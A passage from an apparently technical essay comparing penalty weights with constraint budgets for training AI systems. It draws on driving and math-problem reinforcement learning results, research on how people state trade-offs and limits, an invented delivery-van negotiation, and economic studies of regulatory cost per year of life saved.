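Sweeps are practical in toy problems. Girgis and colleagues tried 18 combinations of two weights in their small grid world. Each combination took about three hours on ordinary processors, including five repetitions. One run of their 3-billion-parameter driving model took nearly 20 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. At that rate, a search of 343 runs would occupy the machine for more than nine months.

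They trained this model on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. The model plans the car's path for the next four seconds, and had already learned to imitate human drivers. Girgis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes to improve its driving. The model had to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. A separate score covered everything else, including progress and comfort. They compared three ways of combining these four objectives:

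- Equal weights gave each objective a weight of 0.25.
- Informed weights reflected how the model drove before this training. The drivable area received 0.8, collisions 0.1, and direction and the remaining score 0.05 each.
- The constrained version used a target of 99% for each of the three rules, and maximised the remaining score.

They tested the models on 450 difficult real scenes (stage 1) and 5,462 synthetic ones (stage 2), in which the car starts from a poor position or heading and has to recover. A scene's total score is zero if the car breaks a rule that the human driver obeyed. The table gives scores out of 100, with stage 1 before stage 2. The first three trained versions use GRPO and standardise each score separately. PPO-Lagrangian has the same 99% targets but uses an older learning algorithm that needs an extra network to predict future rewards and costs.

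| Version | Drivable-area compliance | Progress | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9 / 75.6 | 83.6 / 87.8 | 65.1 / 44.4 |
| Equal weights | 66.1 / 70.5 | 95.4 / 98.1 | 49.0 / 37.0 |
| Informed weights | 76.5 / 73.1 | 89.0 / 94.4 | 62.3 / 38.5 |
| 99% targets | 92.8 / 83.0 | 79.6 / 86.3 | 77.4 / 51.6 |
| 99% targets, PPO-Lagrangian | 89.1 / 81.2 | 72.1 / 76.7 | 73.7 / 53.6 |

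Both sets of weights made the model worse. The model made more progress but left the drivable area more often, even when staying inside it had 80% of the weight. The 99% targets raised compliance in stage 1 by 14 points and reduced progress by 4. The targets also did better than either set of weights when Girgis and colleagues combined the scores before normalising them, with total scores of 74.3 and 43.6.

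The constrained model nevertheless missed all three targets. In stage 1 it avoided causing a collision in 95.7% of scenes and drove in the right direction in 98.9%. In stage 2 these figures fell to 85.3% and 89.7%. During training it had met the drivable-area target, and the multiplier for collisions then rose sharply because collisions had become more frequent. The shortfall therefore seems to come at least partly from the harder test scenes. A 99% target may also have been unrealistic in stage 2, where even a rule-based planner with privileged information about the scene stayed on the drivable area only 90.6% of the time.

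PPO-Lagrangian was better at avoiding collisions, scoring 98.6% in stage 1 and 89.5% in stage 2. It made less progress but had the highest total score of the trained models in stage 2, so the benefit of targets on this benchmark doesn't depend on using GRPO.

The comparison's main weakness is that Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights. A designer who saw the results for the informed weights would probably shift more weight to the rules and train again. Nobody knows how many attempts it would take to match the targets. The targets, however, needed almost no thought, since the same number worked for all three rules.

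The constrained version also depended on fixed weights from the benchmark. Its remaining score is a weighted average of five measures, with weights of 5 each for progress and time to collision, and 2 each for lane-keeping and two measures of comfort. Time to collision is surely a safety measure, yet the model could trade it against progress. With these included, the designer's specification contained three targets and five weights.

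### Mathematics problems

Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They rewarded short answers, subject to targets for correctness, the required format and giving a whole number. They compared their method with GDPO, the weighted method that normalises each reward separately.

| Model size (parameters) | Correctness target | GDPO: correct answers, average length | Constrained GRPO: correct answers, average length |
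|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 62.9%, 297 tokens | 71.2%, 293 tokens |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0%, 330 tokens | 80.2%, 350 tokens |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8%, 127 tokens | 88.7%, 257 tokens |

The constrained models were more accurate at every size. The largest difference was at 7 billion parameters, where the GDPO model's answers were half as long and its accuracy was 12 points lower. Its weight on length may have been too high. The comparison includes only one GDPO setting per model size, so a lower weight might have closed the gap.

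Targets didn't guarantee a good result either. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest accuracy with the largest model, at 89.1%, but only 60.4% and 64.2% with the two smaller ones, where it did worse than GDPO.

The correctness targets took more thought than the 99% used for driving. Girgis and colleagues set a different one for each model size, because a target can be too high for a small model to meet. This required knowing roughly what each model could do. The models met their targets on the training problems but fell 4 to 10 points short on new ones. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose thresholds that can all be met, and that a single impossible one can stall progress on the rest. They suggest tightening the thresholds gradually during training.

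### Comparing equal amounts of effort

In most of these cases, budgets gave better results with less searching. But the weighted methods had very few attempts in the driving and mathematics tests, and in the arena test they had hundreds, chosen without using earlier results. None of these tests compared the best each approach could do within the same limit on total effort.

The classification task from Ramirez and colleagues comes closest. It required at least 70% of the model's predictions to fall in one class. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. Only one weight produced a compromise, putting 76% of predictions in that class with 74% accuracy. The other weights either had almost no effect or put nearly every prediction in the class. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes brought the share to within a quarter of a percentage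 point of 70%, with about 80% accuracy.

That is a large difference for equal effort, but the task was tiny, with one constraint and 200 data points. The multiplier method also had the advantage of responding to the actual share of predictions, whereas the penalty had to use a smooth approximation because ordinary training can't optimise a count directly.

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that adjusting multipliers makes each training run longer but saves several rounds of redesigning the reward, so the project as a whole takes less work. He recommends constraints as the default. This is a developer's judgement of his own method, but such experience may be useful evidence where measurements are lacking. His conclusion also assumes that the designer can write a program to detect each unwanted behaviour, which Roy concedes isn't always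 convenient.

The tests also favour budgets because nearly all of them judge success by whether the system reaches a stated level, such as staying off lava 99% of the time. A designer who knows those levels already has the budgets, but would have to search for weights that meet them. If the van's designer is instead confident that one pedestrian close call is as bad as three rear-end ones, and knows how many deliveries each is worth, one training run with those weights is enough. Using budgets would then require a search for the limits that produce the right trade-off rate.

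Designers who know neither the acceptable levels of harm nor the trade-off rates have to look at several outcomes, whether they use budgets or weights. Trying budgets of 3, 4 and 5 for each of the van's harms takes nine runs, as does trying three values for each weight. Shadow prices can shorten the search because the designer can use them after each run to estimate how many deliveries a looser budget would add, then decide whether those deliveries are worth another close call before training again.

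## Asking people for limits on harms that trade off

Budgets spare the designer a search only if someone can say what the budgets should be. For the invented delivery van, the designer has to ask people how many close calls with pedestrians (P) and with the vehicle behind (R) they would accept per 1,000 km. To answer well, people have to understand the unit, judge whether a level of one harm is acceptable, and judge a set of limits together when tightening one raises another harm. Someone can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a resident may understand the unit and have a sensible view of how many close calls with pedestrians to accept, yet not realise that a stricter pedestrian limit makes the van brake early and endangers the drivers behind it.

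The easiest part for a designer to help people with is the unit in which a limit is stated. A limit of 2.5 close calls per 1,000 km sounds low. If each van drives 200 km a day, the same limit allows each van one close call every two days, and a fleet of 20 vans ten a day. People may well choose different limits depending on which description they see, so the designer should show them all three.

### Limits compared with weights

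No one appears to have published an experiment comparing the budgets people set for several harms with the penalty weights they set for them. The nearest evidence, which bears on harms only indirectly, comes from shopping, where people set limits or weights on product features.

Widing and Talarzyk (1993), in *Electronic Information Systems for Consumers*, compared three computer formats for choosing a product. One applied cutoffs (limits on each feature), another used a weighted score, and the third listed the products in random order. When good values on one feature tended to go with bad values on another, people made better decisions with the weighted score than with either of the other formats. When the features didn't conflict, decisions were equally good in all three.

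The van example shows why cutoffs work badly when features conflict. If the van had to use one policy for every trip, limits of 5 and 5 would rule out everything except Slow, which makes 50 deliveries a day. A weighted score with weights of 3 and 1 would choose Early-braking, which makes 90. But a van allowed to mix policies could make 90 deliveries within the same limits. A shopper can't buy half of one camera and half of another, so the experiment is weaker evidence against budgets than it seems. Such comparisons also favour weights if the researchers define a good decision by a weighted score.

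Later work on online shopping mostly agrees with Widing and Talarzyk. Song, Jones and Gudigantala ran an experiment in which users judged weighted tools more accurate and less effortful than tools that eliminate products by limits (*The effects of incorporating compensatory choice strategies*). Gudigantala, Song and Jones (2008) concluded from a review of existing studies that weighted tools also do better on satisfaction and confidence (*How Well Do E-Commerce Web Sites Support Compensatory and Non-Compensatory Decision Strategies?*). They also examined the websites of 375 American companies and found moderate support for choosing by limits and virtually none for choosing by weights, so most people have probably had much more practice with limits.

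It is less clear that the weights people enter are any good. Olson and Widing, in *Are interactive decision AIDS better than passive decision AIDS?*, used difficult lists of 20 to 30 brands, each rated on six features. Ranking the brands with equal weights worked at least as well as using the users' own weights. Weighted tools may therefore help mainly because they let a product's strengths make up for its weaknesses. That benefit doesn't help a designer who needs to know how much worse a pedestrian close call is than a rear-end one.

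### Errors in stating weights

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes people often make when stating trade-off rates. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) points out that judging outcomes under numerical weights is hard because people have to put a number on how good or bad each part of an outcome is, as well as combine the parts.

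The best-documented error is that people adjust their swing weights too little when ranges change. A swing weight should shrink in proportion when the range it covers shrinks. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range and found this error under both of the methods they tested.

Von Nitzsch and Weber used an index to measure how much people adjust their weights, where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected results from eight studies. Von Nitzsch and Weber's values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, and a 2005 study found the same mean. In another paper, five of six experiments showed no adjustment.

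The index depends heavily on how people are asked. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods. According to Monat's summary, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people stated trade-offs between criteria. Fischer's explanation is that people take account of ranges to the extent that the question makes them compare changes on different criteria.

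Even 0.62 may not be enough. In an example from Monat, a buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900, so they barely differ in price, and the most expensive one is the best on everything else. On each criterion, the best car gets 10 points and the worst gets 0. The table shows the total scores under Monat's weights.

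| Adjustment for range | Weight on price | Accord ($16,100) | Saturn ($16,000) | Cavalier ($15,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Cavalier still ranks first with the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swing weighting, even though few buyers would give up so much to save $200. Monat chose the example to show the error at its worst, and concedes that under-adjustment often doesn't change the decision.

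For the van, the error could be large. In the earlier example with better sensors, the pedestrian swing should have fallen from 80 points to 20. If the designer made only a third of that cut, lowering it to 60, one pedestrian close call would count as much as 15 deliveries instead of 5.

Monat's remedy is to set the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels that people can imagine or have experienced, rather than the best and worst among the available options, and then to ask about importance. The van's pedestrian scale, for example, might always run from 0 to 20 close calls. People would then have no reason to change the weight when the sensors improve, just as they have no reason to change a limit.

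Another error comes from how the designer divides the harms. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that people give an objective more total weight when it is split into several detailed parts. According to *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), the participants were 256 graduate students at a business school in Aachen who were evaluating a future job.

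One explanation, from *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start by giving every item on a list the same weight, then move towards what they really think, but not far enough. Someone weighing deliveries, pedestrians and following drivers would start with a third of the weight on each. If the designer lists child and adult pedestrians separately, each of the four items starts with a quarter, so the combined starting weight for pedestrians rises from a third to half. A designer could steer the answer this way, deliberately or by accident.

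Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that the evidence consists of averages over large groups, which don't describe any individual and tend towards even weights anyway. Their objection matters if one designer sets the weights alone. It is less reassuring for a city that surveys its residents and uses the average, because the split distorts that average.

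People also disagree with one another and with themselves. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a user study in which people tuned the reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land safely. Their final weights varied widely, including the weight on crashing. Some of that variation may be harmless, since multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the best policy. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021), a study of robot controllers, the experimenters asked each participant about the same objectives in four ways and derived a set of weights from each set of answers. They then gave each objective an interval of weights instead of a single number. A designer can do the same for the van and check whether the best policy changes within those intervals.

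### Errors in stating limits

Researchers have studied limits less than weights, but some of the same problems probably apply. If the van's designer asks for separate limits on close calls with children and with adults, someone who would have allowed 2.5 in total might say 2 for each, which adds up to 4. Asking for the total as well would reveal the inconsistency.

The starting point of a question can also pull the answer towards it, which is called anchoring. Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods*, call this effect well documented and say that it often greatly affects the outcome of a decision. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* reports an experiment in which 320 people had to find the level of a criterion halfway in value between the worst and the best. For the van, this would be the number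 of close calls at which getting down from 10 to that number is worth as much as getting from there down to 2. The level that the analyst suggested first shifted people's answers.

Anchoring affects weights too. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) used swing weighting and another rating method with a different starting point to ask university students about choosing a means of transport. The two methods showed different degrees of anchoring. Switching from limits to weights doesn't avoid the problem, but a designer can measure it by starting half of the people at 0 close calls and the other half at 10.

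The usual argument for limits is that many people find it easier to say what level they want than at what rate they would trade one thing for another. Such a level is called an aspiration level, and a set of them, one for each objective, is called a reference point. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, showed that any reference point, attainable or not, can replace weights. A computer can use it to find an efficient outcome, meaning one where improving any objective would make another worse.

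A simple version finds the policy whose largest miss is as small as possible. Suppose people want 90 deliveries a day and no more than 2.5 close calls of each kind. The van can't do all of this. If a miss of 20 deliveries counts as much as a miss of one close call per 1,000 km, the computer minimises the largest of

(90 − deliveries)/20, P − 2.5 and R − 2.5.

The answer is 65 deliveries with 3.75 close calls of each kind, which makes each of the three expressions equal 1.25. People gave three levels they understood and got a workable compromise. But the 20 in the formula is an exchange rate, and a different number would have produced a different compromise. If the software supplies the 20 as a default, whoever chose it made a value judgement that the people giving the levels never saw.

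### Refusing to trade

Some people won't trade certain things, no matter what they are offered in return. Psychologists call these protected or sacred values. Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending money to save a child's life and spending it on the hospital's other needs. People condemned an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who then saved the child. They didn't condemn an administrator for taking a long time to choose between the lives of two children.

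This suggests that people will resist some of the van designer's questions more than others. "How many deliveries is a pedestrian close call worth?" sets safety against commerce, and many people may refuse to answer or give an absurdly high number in protest. "How many rear-end close calls would you accept to avoid one with a pedestrian?" sets one person's safety against another's, which people may find painful but legitimate.

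Limits seem to avoid the offensive question because people can name a level without mentioning deliveries, which makes it easier to get an answer. But the trade remains, since every binding budget has a shadow price in deliveries, and people who were never told about the trade may feel deceived when they find out.

Someone with a protected value may also express their refusal to trade by giving a limit of zero. No van can meet that limit in traffic, so the designer will later find that the set of budgets can't be met. The designer should ask whether the person would rather have no van at all, instead of quietly replacing the zero with the lowest figure the van can achieve. Some will say yes, which is a clear vote against deployment. Others will say they meant "as low as possible", which is a request for a high priority and not for a particular limit.

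### Seeing the alternatives

Before people can judge a set of limits, they need to see how the harms are related. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an interface could help people see this for software that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. The software can flag people who would not have reoffended or clear people who then do, and reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. Making the mistakes more equal between racial groups or between men and women also increases the total number of mistakes.

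Yu and colleagues trained a family of prediction models covering a wide range of compromises. In the interface, users moved one control to trade the two kinds of mistake against each other and another to trade total mistakes against equality between groups. The results appeared either as coloured dots in four boxes or as plain text. They recruited 301 people online and analysed the answers of the 286 who passed an attention check. About a third of them saw no interface, a third used the dots and a third used the text.

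Without an interface, people answered 63.2% of the comprehension questions correctly but only 36.7% of the questions about trade-offs. They got 55.8% of the trade-off questions right with the dots and 65.6% with the text. The difference between the two designs was not statistically significant, so plain text seems to be enough. There were only two trade-off questions, and people still got more than a third of the answers wrong with either design.

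People who had not used an interface rated their own understanding of the trade-offs about as highly as those who had. A designer therefore can't rely on people to say when they are confused. It would be safer to set a short test, such as asking what happens to the drivers behind if the van keeps making 70 deliveries a day but the pedestrian limit falls from 4 to 3. (Rear-end close calls rise from 4 to 5.)

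People using the interface chose such different compromises that an average of their choices would describe few of them. When trading off the two kinds of mistake, 29.4% picked the model in the middle, which made the fewest mistakes overall. When trading off accuracy and equality, 21.8% chose the most equal model and 16.8% the most accurate. On one curve in the paper, going from the most accurate model to the most equal one reduces the disparity between Black and white defendants from 158 mistakes to 21. It also raises the total number of mistakes from 1,253 to 1,651, which is nearly three extra mistakes for each one taken off the disparity.

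After using the interface, about 22% of people trusted such predictions more and 25% trusted them less. Some of those who lost trust had noticed that whoever sets the controls can get almost any result they want. Their reaction seems healthy, given that the choice affects other people's safety.

Yu and colleagues also interviewed six criminal justice experts, who all understood the trade-offs easily. One imagined stakeholders saying that one kind of mistake is three times worse than the other. That is a trade-off rate, so at least one expert expects people to think in weights. Another said that the interface makes the choice clear but can't settle where the line should be.

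Other tools let people revise what they want as they go. Pu and Chen (2008) observe in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* that people can state inconsistent preferences and that many tools don't help them enough. Pu, Chen and Kumar (2008), in *Evaluating product search and recommender systems for E-commerce environments*, describe a system in which someone looking for a flat states a few wishes and sees seven matches. The user picks one and marks what should be better, such as the floor area, and what may get worse, such as the journey to work. The system then shows flats that fit, and people usually repeat this process three or four times. In the paper's two user studies, people made better decisions, took less time and made fewer errors than with an ordinary sorted list.

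Recent systems hold a similar exchange in plain language. In an example from *LILO* (2025), the decision maker gives a minimum for each of four outcomes and explains that larger shortfalls matter more. The system then describes two results that each miss at least one minimum and asks which is better and why. This is close to what the van's designer needs, but another program played the decision maker, so the example isn't evidence of how people would cope.

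In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), designers led the search for a good design themselves, followed an optimiser's suggestions, or shared control with it through conversation. Their sense of control differed significantly between following the optimiser and sharing control, but not between sharing control and leading. This supports giving people an active part in the search, especially if others will later hold them responsible for the limits.

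People's impressions of safety can't replace measurements of harm, however. *BlurDriving* (2026) reports two studies in which drivers in virtual reality adjusted how the display blurred parts of the scene. Their preferred settings differed widely. Their ratings of how safe or manageable the driving felt agreed more closely with one another than with how safely they drove, and the blur had no measurable effect on driving performance. If residents rode along in the van, they might prefer whichever policy felt smoothest. The designer should ask them about measured rates of close calls and treat comfort separately.

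### A joint procedure for the van

It is natural to ask people for limits first, but the conversation also has to cover trade-offs. *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments* tested a shopping aid in which shoppers enter both minimum acceptable levels and importance weights, so it is possible to ask people for both. For harms to several groups of people, a procedure could run as follows.

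1. Explain each harm in more than one unit, and check that people understand.
2. Ask everyone for their limits separately, before they see what the system can do, and write down their reasons.
3. Test whether the system can meet all the limits at once.
4. If it can't, show a few achievable alternatives, with the task performance and trade-off rates that go with each. Always include not using the system.
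5. Let people say what they want improved and what they would give up, and show new alternatives until they settle or reach deadlock.
6. Record the original limits, the final ones, who gave way and why.

Suppose a residents' association asks for at most 2.5 pedestrian close calls per 1,000 km, a drivers' club asks for at most 2.5 rear-end close calls over the same distance, and the operator hopes for 80 deliveries a day. Each group has a sensible view about the harm it cares about, but the van can't satisfy both at once. The designer shows them these options.

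| Option (invented) | P | R | Deliveries per day | Compared with limits of 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No van | None | None | 0 | No close calls, but no deliveries |
| A | 3 | 3 | 50 | |
| B | 3 | 4 | 60 | One more rear-end close call for 10 deliveries |
| C | 2.5 | 5.5 | 70 | Five more rear-end close calls for each pedestrian one avoided, and 20 more deliveries |
| D | 4 | 4 | 70 | One more of each for 20 deliveries |
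| E | 5 | 5 | 90 | Two more of each for 40 deliveries |

The residents prefer C at first because it keeps their limit. The drivers' club points out that its members would face more than twice the danger they had said they would accept. When the residents see the rate of five to one, they agree to 3. The operator then asks the drivers' club to accept 5 rear-end close calls, which would allow 70 deliveries. The club refuses but accepts 4, and they settle on option B.

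| Party (invented) | Asked for | Accepted | Reason for giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | P at most 2.5 | 3 | Keeping 2.5 would have meant an R of at least 5.5 |
| Drivers' club | R at most 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 because of the clash, and 1 to allow ten more deliveries |
| Operator | 80 deliveries | 60 | Neither group would accept the extra close calls |

The record separates two kinds of concession, which the final limits alone would not show. Once the residents had settled on 3, the van could not get rear-end close calls below 3, so the drivers' club had to give up the first 0.5 for the van to run at all. It gave up the rest so that the operator could make more deliveries. Its members may get little from those deliveries, and could fairly ask for something in return, such as brighter brake lights.

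The choice also gives information about weights. The drivers' club accepted B over A, so it treated the fourth rear-end close call as no worse than losing ten deliveries. It refused to go from 4 to 5 close calls for another ten deliveries, so it treated the fifth as at least as bad as losing ten. A fixed weight fits both answers only if it is exactly 10. More probably, people regard each extra close call as worse than the one before, which a budget reflects better than a fixed weight.

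With hundreds of people instead of three parties, the designer has to combine their answers. Taking the strictest limit anyone gives for each harm would often recreate the clash. Averaging the limits works better, provided everyone has first chosen an achievable option. Because the van can mix policies, the average of achievable sets of limits is also achievable, and it allows at least the average number of deliveries. If half the people choose C and half choose its mirror image (limits of 5.5 and 2.5), the average is D, which also allows 70 deliveries.

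The average may still satisfy nobody, as the divided opinions in Yu and colleagues' experiment suggest. It can also give too little weight to the people most at risk, if the survey includes many more drivers than pedestrians. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* similarly warns that a single reward learned from everybody's answers may suit the majority but not reflect a minority's conflicting preferences. Asking each group for its limit separately, and recording which groups gave way, makes these conflicts easier to notice.

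### When the developer's present ability sets the limit

A serious weakness of this procedure is that all the options come from the van as it is today, so a developer with poor sensors shows people poor options and gets looser limits. The residents moved from 2.5 to 3 because of what this van can do, although their view of what pedestrians should have to face may not have changed. Anchoring makes this worse, since people who spend an afternoon looking at options with 3, 4 and 5 close calls may come to think of 3 as strict.

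The developer also controls how well it trains the van and which results it shows. Suppose training had never found Early-braking. The van would then need a pedestrian limit of at least 4.25 to make 60 deliveries a day, and the residents would have no way of knowing that 3 was possible. A developer who wanted looser limits could get them by stopping training early.

One reply is that hiding the options doesn't remove the developer's influence. If the residents and the drivers' club had given their limits without seeing the options, the engineers would have found later that the limits conflicted and chosen a fix themselves. The van's present ability would have shaped the result just as much, with nobody outside the company watching. This seems right, and it is a good reason to show people the options, but it doesn't answer the worry that the options are worse than they need to be.

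That requires the original limits to keep some force after the compromise. Wierzbicki's result helps because a target doesn't have to be attainable to be useful. The city can keep 2.5 and 2.5 as its targets, permit 3 and 4 for one year, and require the operator to return with new measurements. At the review, people should look at their first answers and give their limits again before they see the new options. If better sensors have made 2.5 and 2.5 achievable, the operator would need a good argument for keeping the looser limits.

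Someone other than the developer should also check the options, for example by training the van independently or comparing it with competitors' vehicles. "No van" must also be a real choice. If the city has already promised the operator a licence, people are choosing only among the harms the operator can offer, and the old targets will give it little reason to improve. If a law sets a limit, the designer should leave it out of the bargaining and show only options that comply.

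## What separate limits have done in public regulation

Governments have limited harms one by one for decades. One agency limits benzene in the air, another writes safety standards for cars, and each works under its own laws. The negotiators in the van example could compare every harm in a single table, but regulators who write one rule at a time may never see one. Economists have tried to build one afterwards by calculating how much each rule costs for the protection it gives.

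### What a year of life costs

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995) collected published analyses of 587 American measures that reduce the risk of early death. For each measure, it divided the net cost by the years of life saved. The net cost can be negative. For example, advising pregnant women to stop smoking saves more in medical treatment than it costs in doctors' time.

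They also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, as Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, explains in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). Someone who escapes death at 35 and lives to 77 gains 42 years, but the last counts as only an eighth of a year, and all 42 together count as about 17.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
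|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

The spread was enormous. Some measures saved money, while others would have cost more than $10 billion per year of life.

Tammy Tengs, who led the study, gave examples in a 1997 report for the NCPA, a think tank. Screening and treating Black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per year of life saved. Controlling radioactive emissions at plants that refine phosphorus cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, about 23,000 times as much. Moving $45,000 a year from the phosphorus plants to screening would pay for the one-fifth of Black newborns not being screened, and add 192 years of life.

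### Spending the same money differently

Tengs and her supervisor, John Graham, then asked how much a general reallocation could achieve. They had national figures for 185 of the measures, which according to the NCPA report cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1.23 million years of life. The best plan funded every measure that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life and none that cost more, so that figure is the shadow price of the whole $21.4 billion budget.

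Heinzerling quotes the result that the same money could have saved 60,200 more lives each year. Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. That saving exceeds the total cost of the measures, presumably because the cheapest ones save money.

The same reasoning applies to the invented van. Suppose two towns each have one van, both vans drive the same distance, and both towns allow 4 pedestrian close calls per 1,000 km. The first town allows 8 rear-end close calls and the second allows 4. Allowing one more pedestrian close call per 1,000 km would add 1.25 deliveries a day in the first town and 10 in the second. If the first town tightened its pedestrian limit to 3 and the second loosened its limit to 5, the average rate of pedestrian close calls would stay the same and the vans would make 8.75 more deliveries a day in total. But pedestrians in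 the second town would be in more danger, and rear-end close calls in the first would rise from 7 to 7.5.

### How much of the loss comes from regulation

Heinzerling shows that the 60,000 lost lives Graham called "statistical murder" are not a measure of the harm done by bad regulation, although many people took the figure as one. More than half of the possible gain came from medicine, where much of the waste has nothing to do with legal limits. Only about 5% came from controlling toxic substances, and less than 2% from moving money between measures within the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

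She also found that the EPA had never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the study. Tengs said the calculation treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unimplemented, so it must have treated at least 59 of those 79 as at least partly in force. If nobody was spending money on those measures, there was none to move elsewhere. Tengs replied that experts the team consulted had said some measures might be partly in place even without a rule. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would voluntarily adopt such expensive controls, and she seems right unless there is evidence that they did.

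Some of the spread also reflects disagreement among analysts. The 587 measures include two estimates for controlling arsenic at the same kind of glass plant, $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. The most expensive entry, at $99 billion, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that nobody had proposed as a rule.

Tengs did a separate calculation for 139 government regulations, leaving out the medical measures. According to the NCPA report, these regulations cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 years of life, when the same money could have saved 211,000. This calculation is closer to a test of separate limits, but it probably has the same problem with unimplemented rules.

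The prices still look very unequal among individual decisions. The government banned three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles, which saved money, and adopted a rule on benzene from waste operations that cost $19 million per year of life. It considered but did not adopt a safety standard for electricity workers that would have cost $59,000 per year of life. So 60,000 is a poor estimate of the deaths that result from separate limits, but there is fairly good evidence that such limits can imply very different prices. The figures are averages for whole measures. The last and most difficult reduction under a rule usually costs more than the average, so the shadow prices may be even further apart.

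### When unequal prices might be justified

Analysts usually estimate the cost of a rule before it takes effect. Heinzerling argues that these estimates overstate the cost of environmental rules, because part of the rules' purpose is to make firms develop cheaper ways of reducing pollution. The calculations also leave out nonfatal illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and deaths that analysts can't quantify. For toxic substances, cancer is often the only cause of death they can count.

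Discounting further lowers the value of preventing cancer, because the disease often appears decades after exposure. At 5% a year, a death 30 years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today. Tengs defended discounting by arguing that, without it, a government would always do better to invest its money and save more lives later. Heinzerling replies that the cost of saving lives may rise, and that pollution released today can't be prevented 30 years later.

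These objections to the figures for toxic substances are serious, but discounting over 30 years accounts for a factor of only about four. Errors elsewhere would have to be very large to explain a 23,000-fold gap.

Society may also have good reasons to pay unequal prices. People who live beside a chemical plant haven't agreed to its risks the way a mountaineer accepts those of climbing. They may dread a slow death from cancer more than a sudden one, or think that a company owes its neighbours protection even when the money would save more lives elsewhere. Some hold protected values and would reject any price. Fairness doesn't always favour the expensive measure, though. In Tengs's example, the missing cheap measure would have helped Black newborns.

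A regulator who accepts these reasons should still be able to say roughly how much more the protection is worth. People can debate whether to pay ten times as much because a risk is involuntary. A much larger ratio that nobody calculated is more likely to be an accident of who wrote which rule.

### Prices and quantities

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) is the standard comparison of a price on harm with a limit, for a single pollutant. If the regulator knows every cost and benefit, and the cost curves have the usual shape, a tax and a limit set at the right levels lead to the same amount of pollution. Finding either level takes the same information.

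The choice matters when the regulator is unsure what it will cost firms to reduce pollution. Let m be the rate at which the cost of one more unit of reduction rises as firms do more, and b the rate at which its benefit falls. Suppose each unit turns out to cost θ more than expected. Then:

- The ideal reduction is θ/(b + m) smaller than planned.
- Under a limit, the reduction stays as planned, so it is too large by θ/(b + m).
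- Under a tax, firms reduce pollution by θ/m less than planned, which is too little.

The error under the tax is b/m times the error under the limit. The tax is therefore better if b is less than m, and the limit is better if b is greater. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the tax is

σ²(m − b) / (2m²),

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of one more unit.

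A limit is best when missing the target slightly does great damage. Weitzman's examples include pollution close to the level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. If each unit of pollution does about the same damage at any pollution level, b is close to zero and a tax is better. Weitzman also warns that prices can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than quantities can, so a cautious planner who is unsure of the curves may prefer a limit.

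### When reducing one pollutant affects another

*Prices vs quantities with multiple pollutants* (Ambec and Coria, 2013) extended this analysis to two pollutants. Catalytic converters reduce two kinds of pollution from cars at once, whereas scrubbers in power stations remove acids but use energy, which increases carbon dioxide emissions.

In the 2011 working-paper version, a firm that reduces the pollutants by q₁ and q₂ has costs of

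(m/2)(q₁² + q₂²) + ωq₁q₂ + θ(q₁ + q₂).

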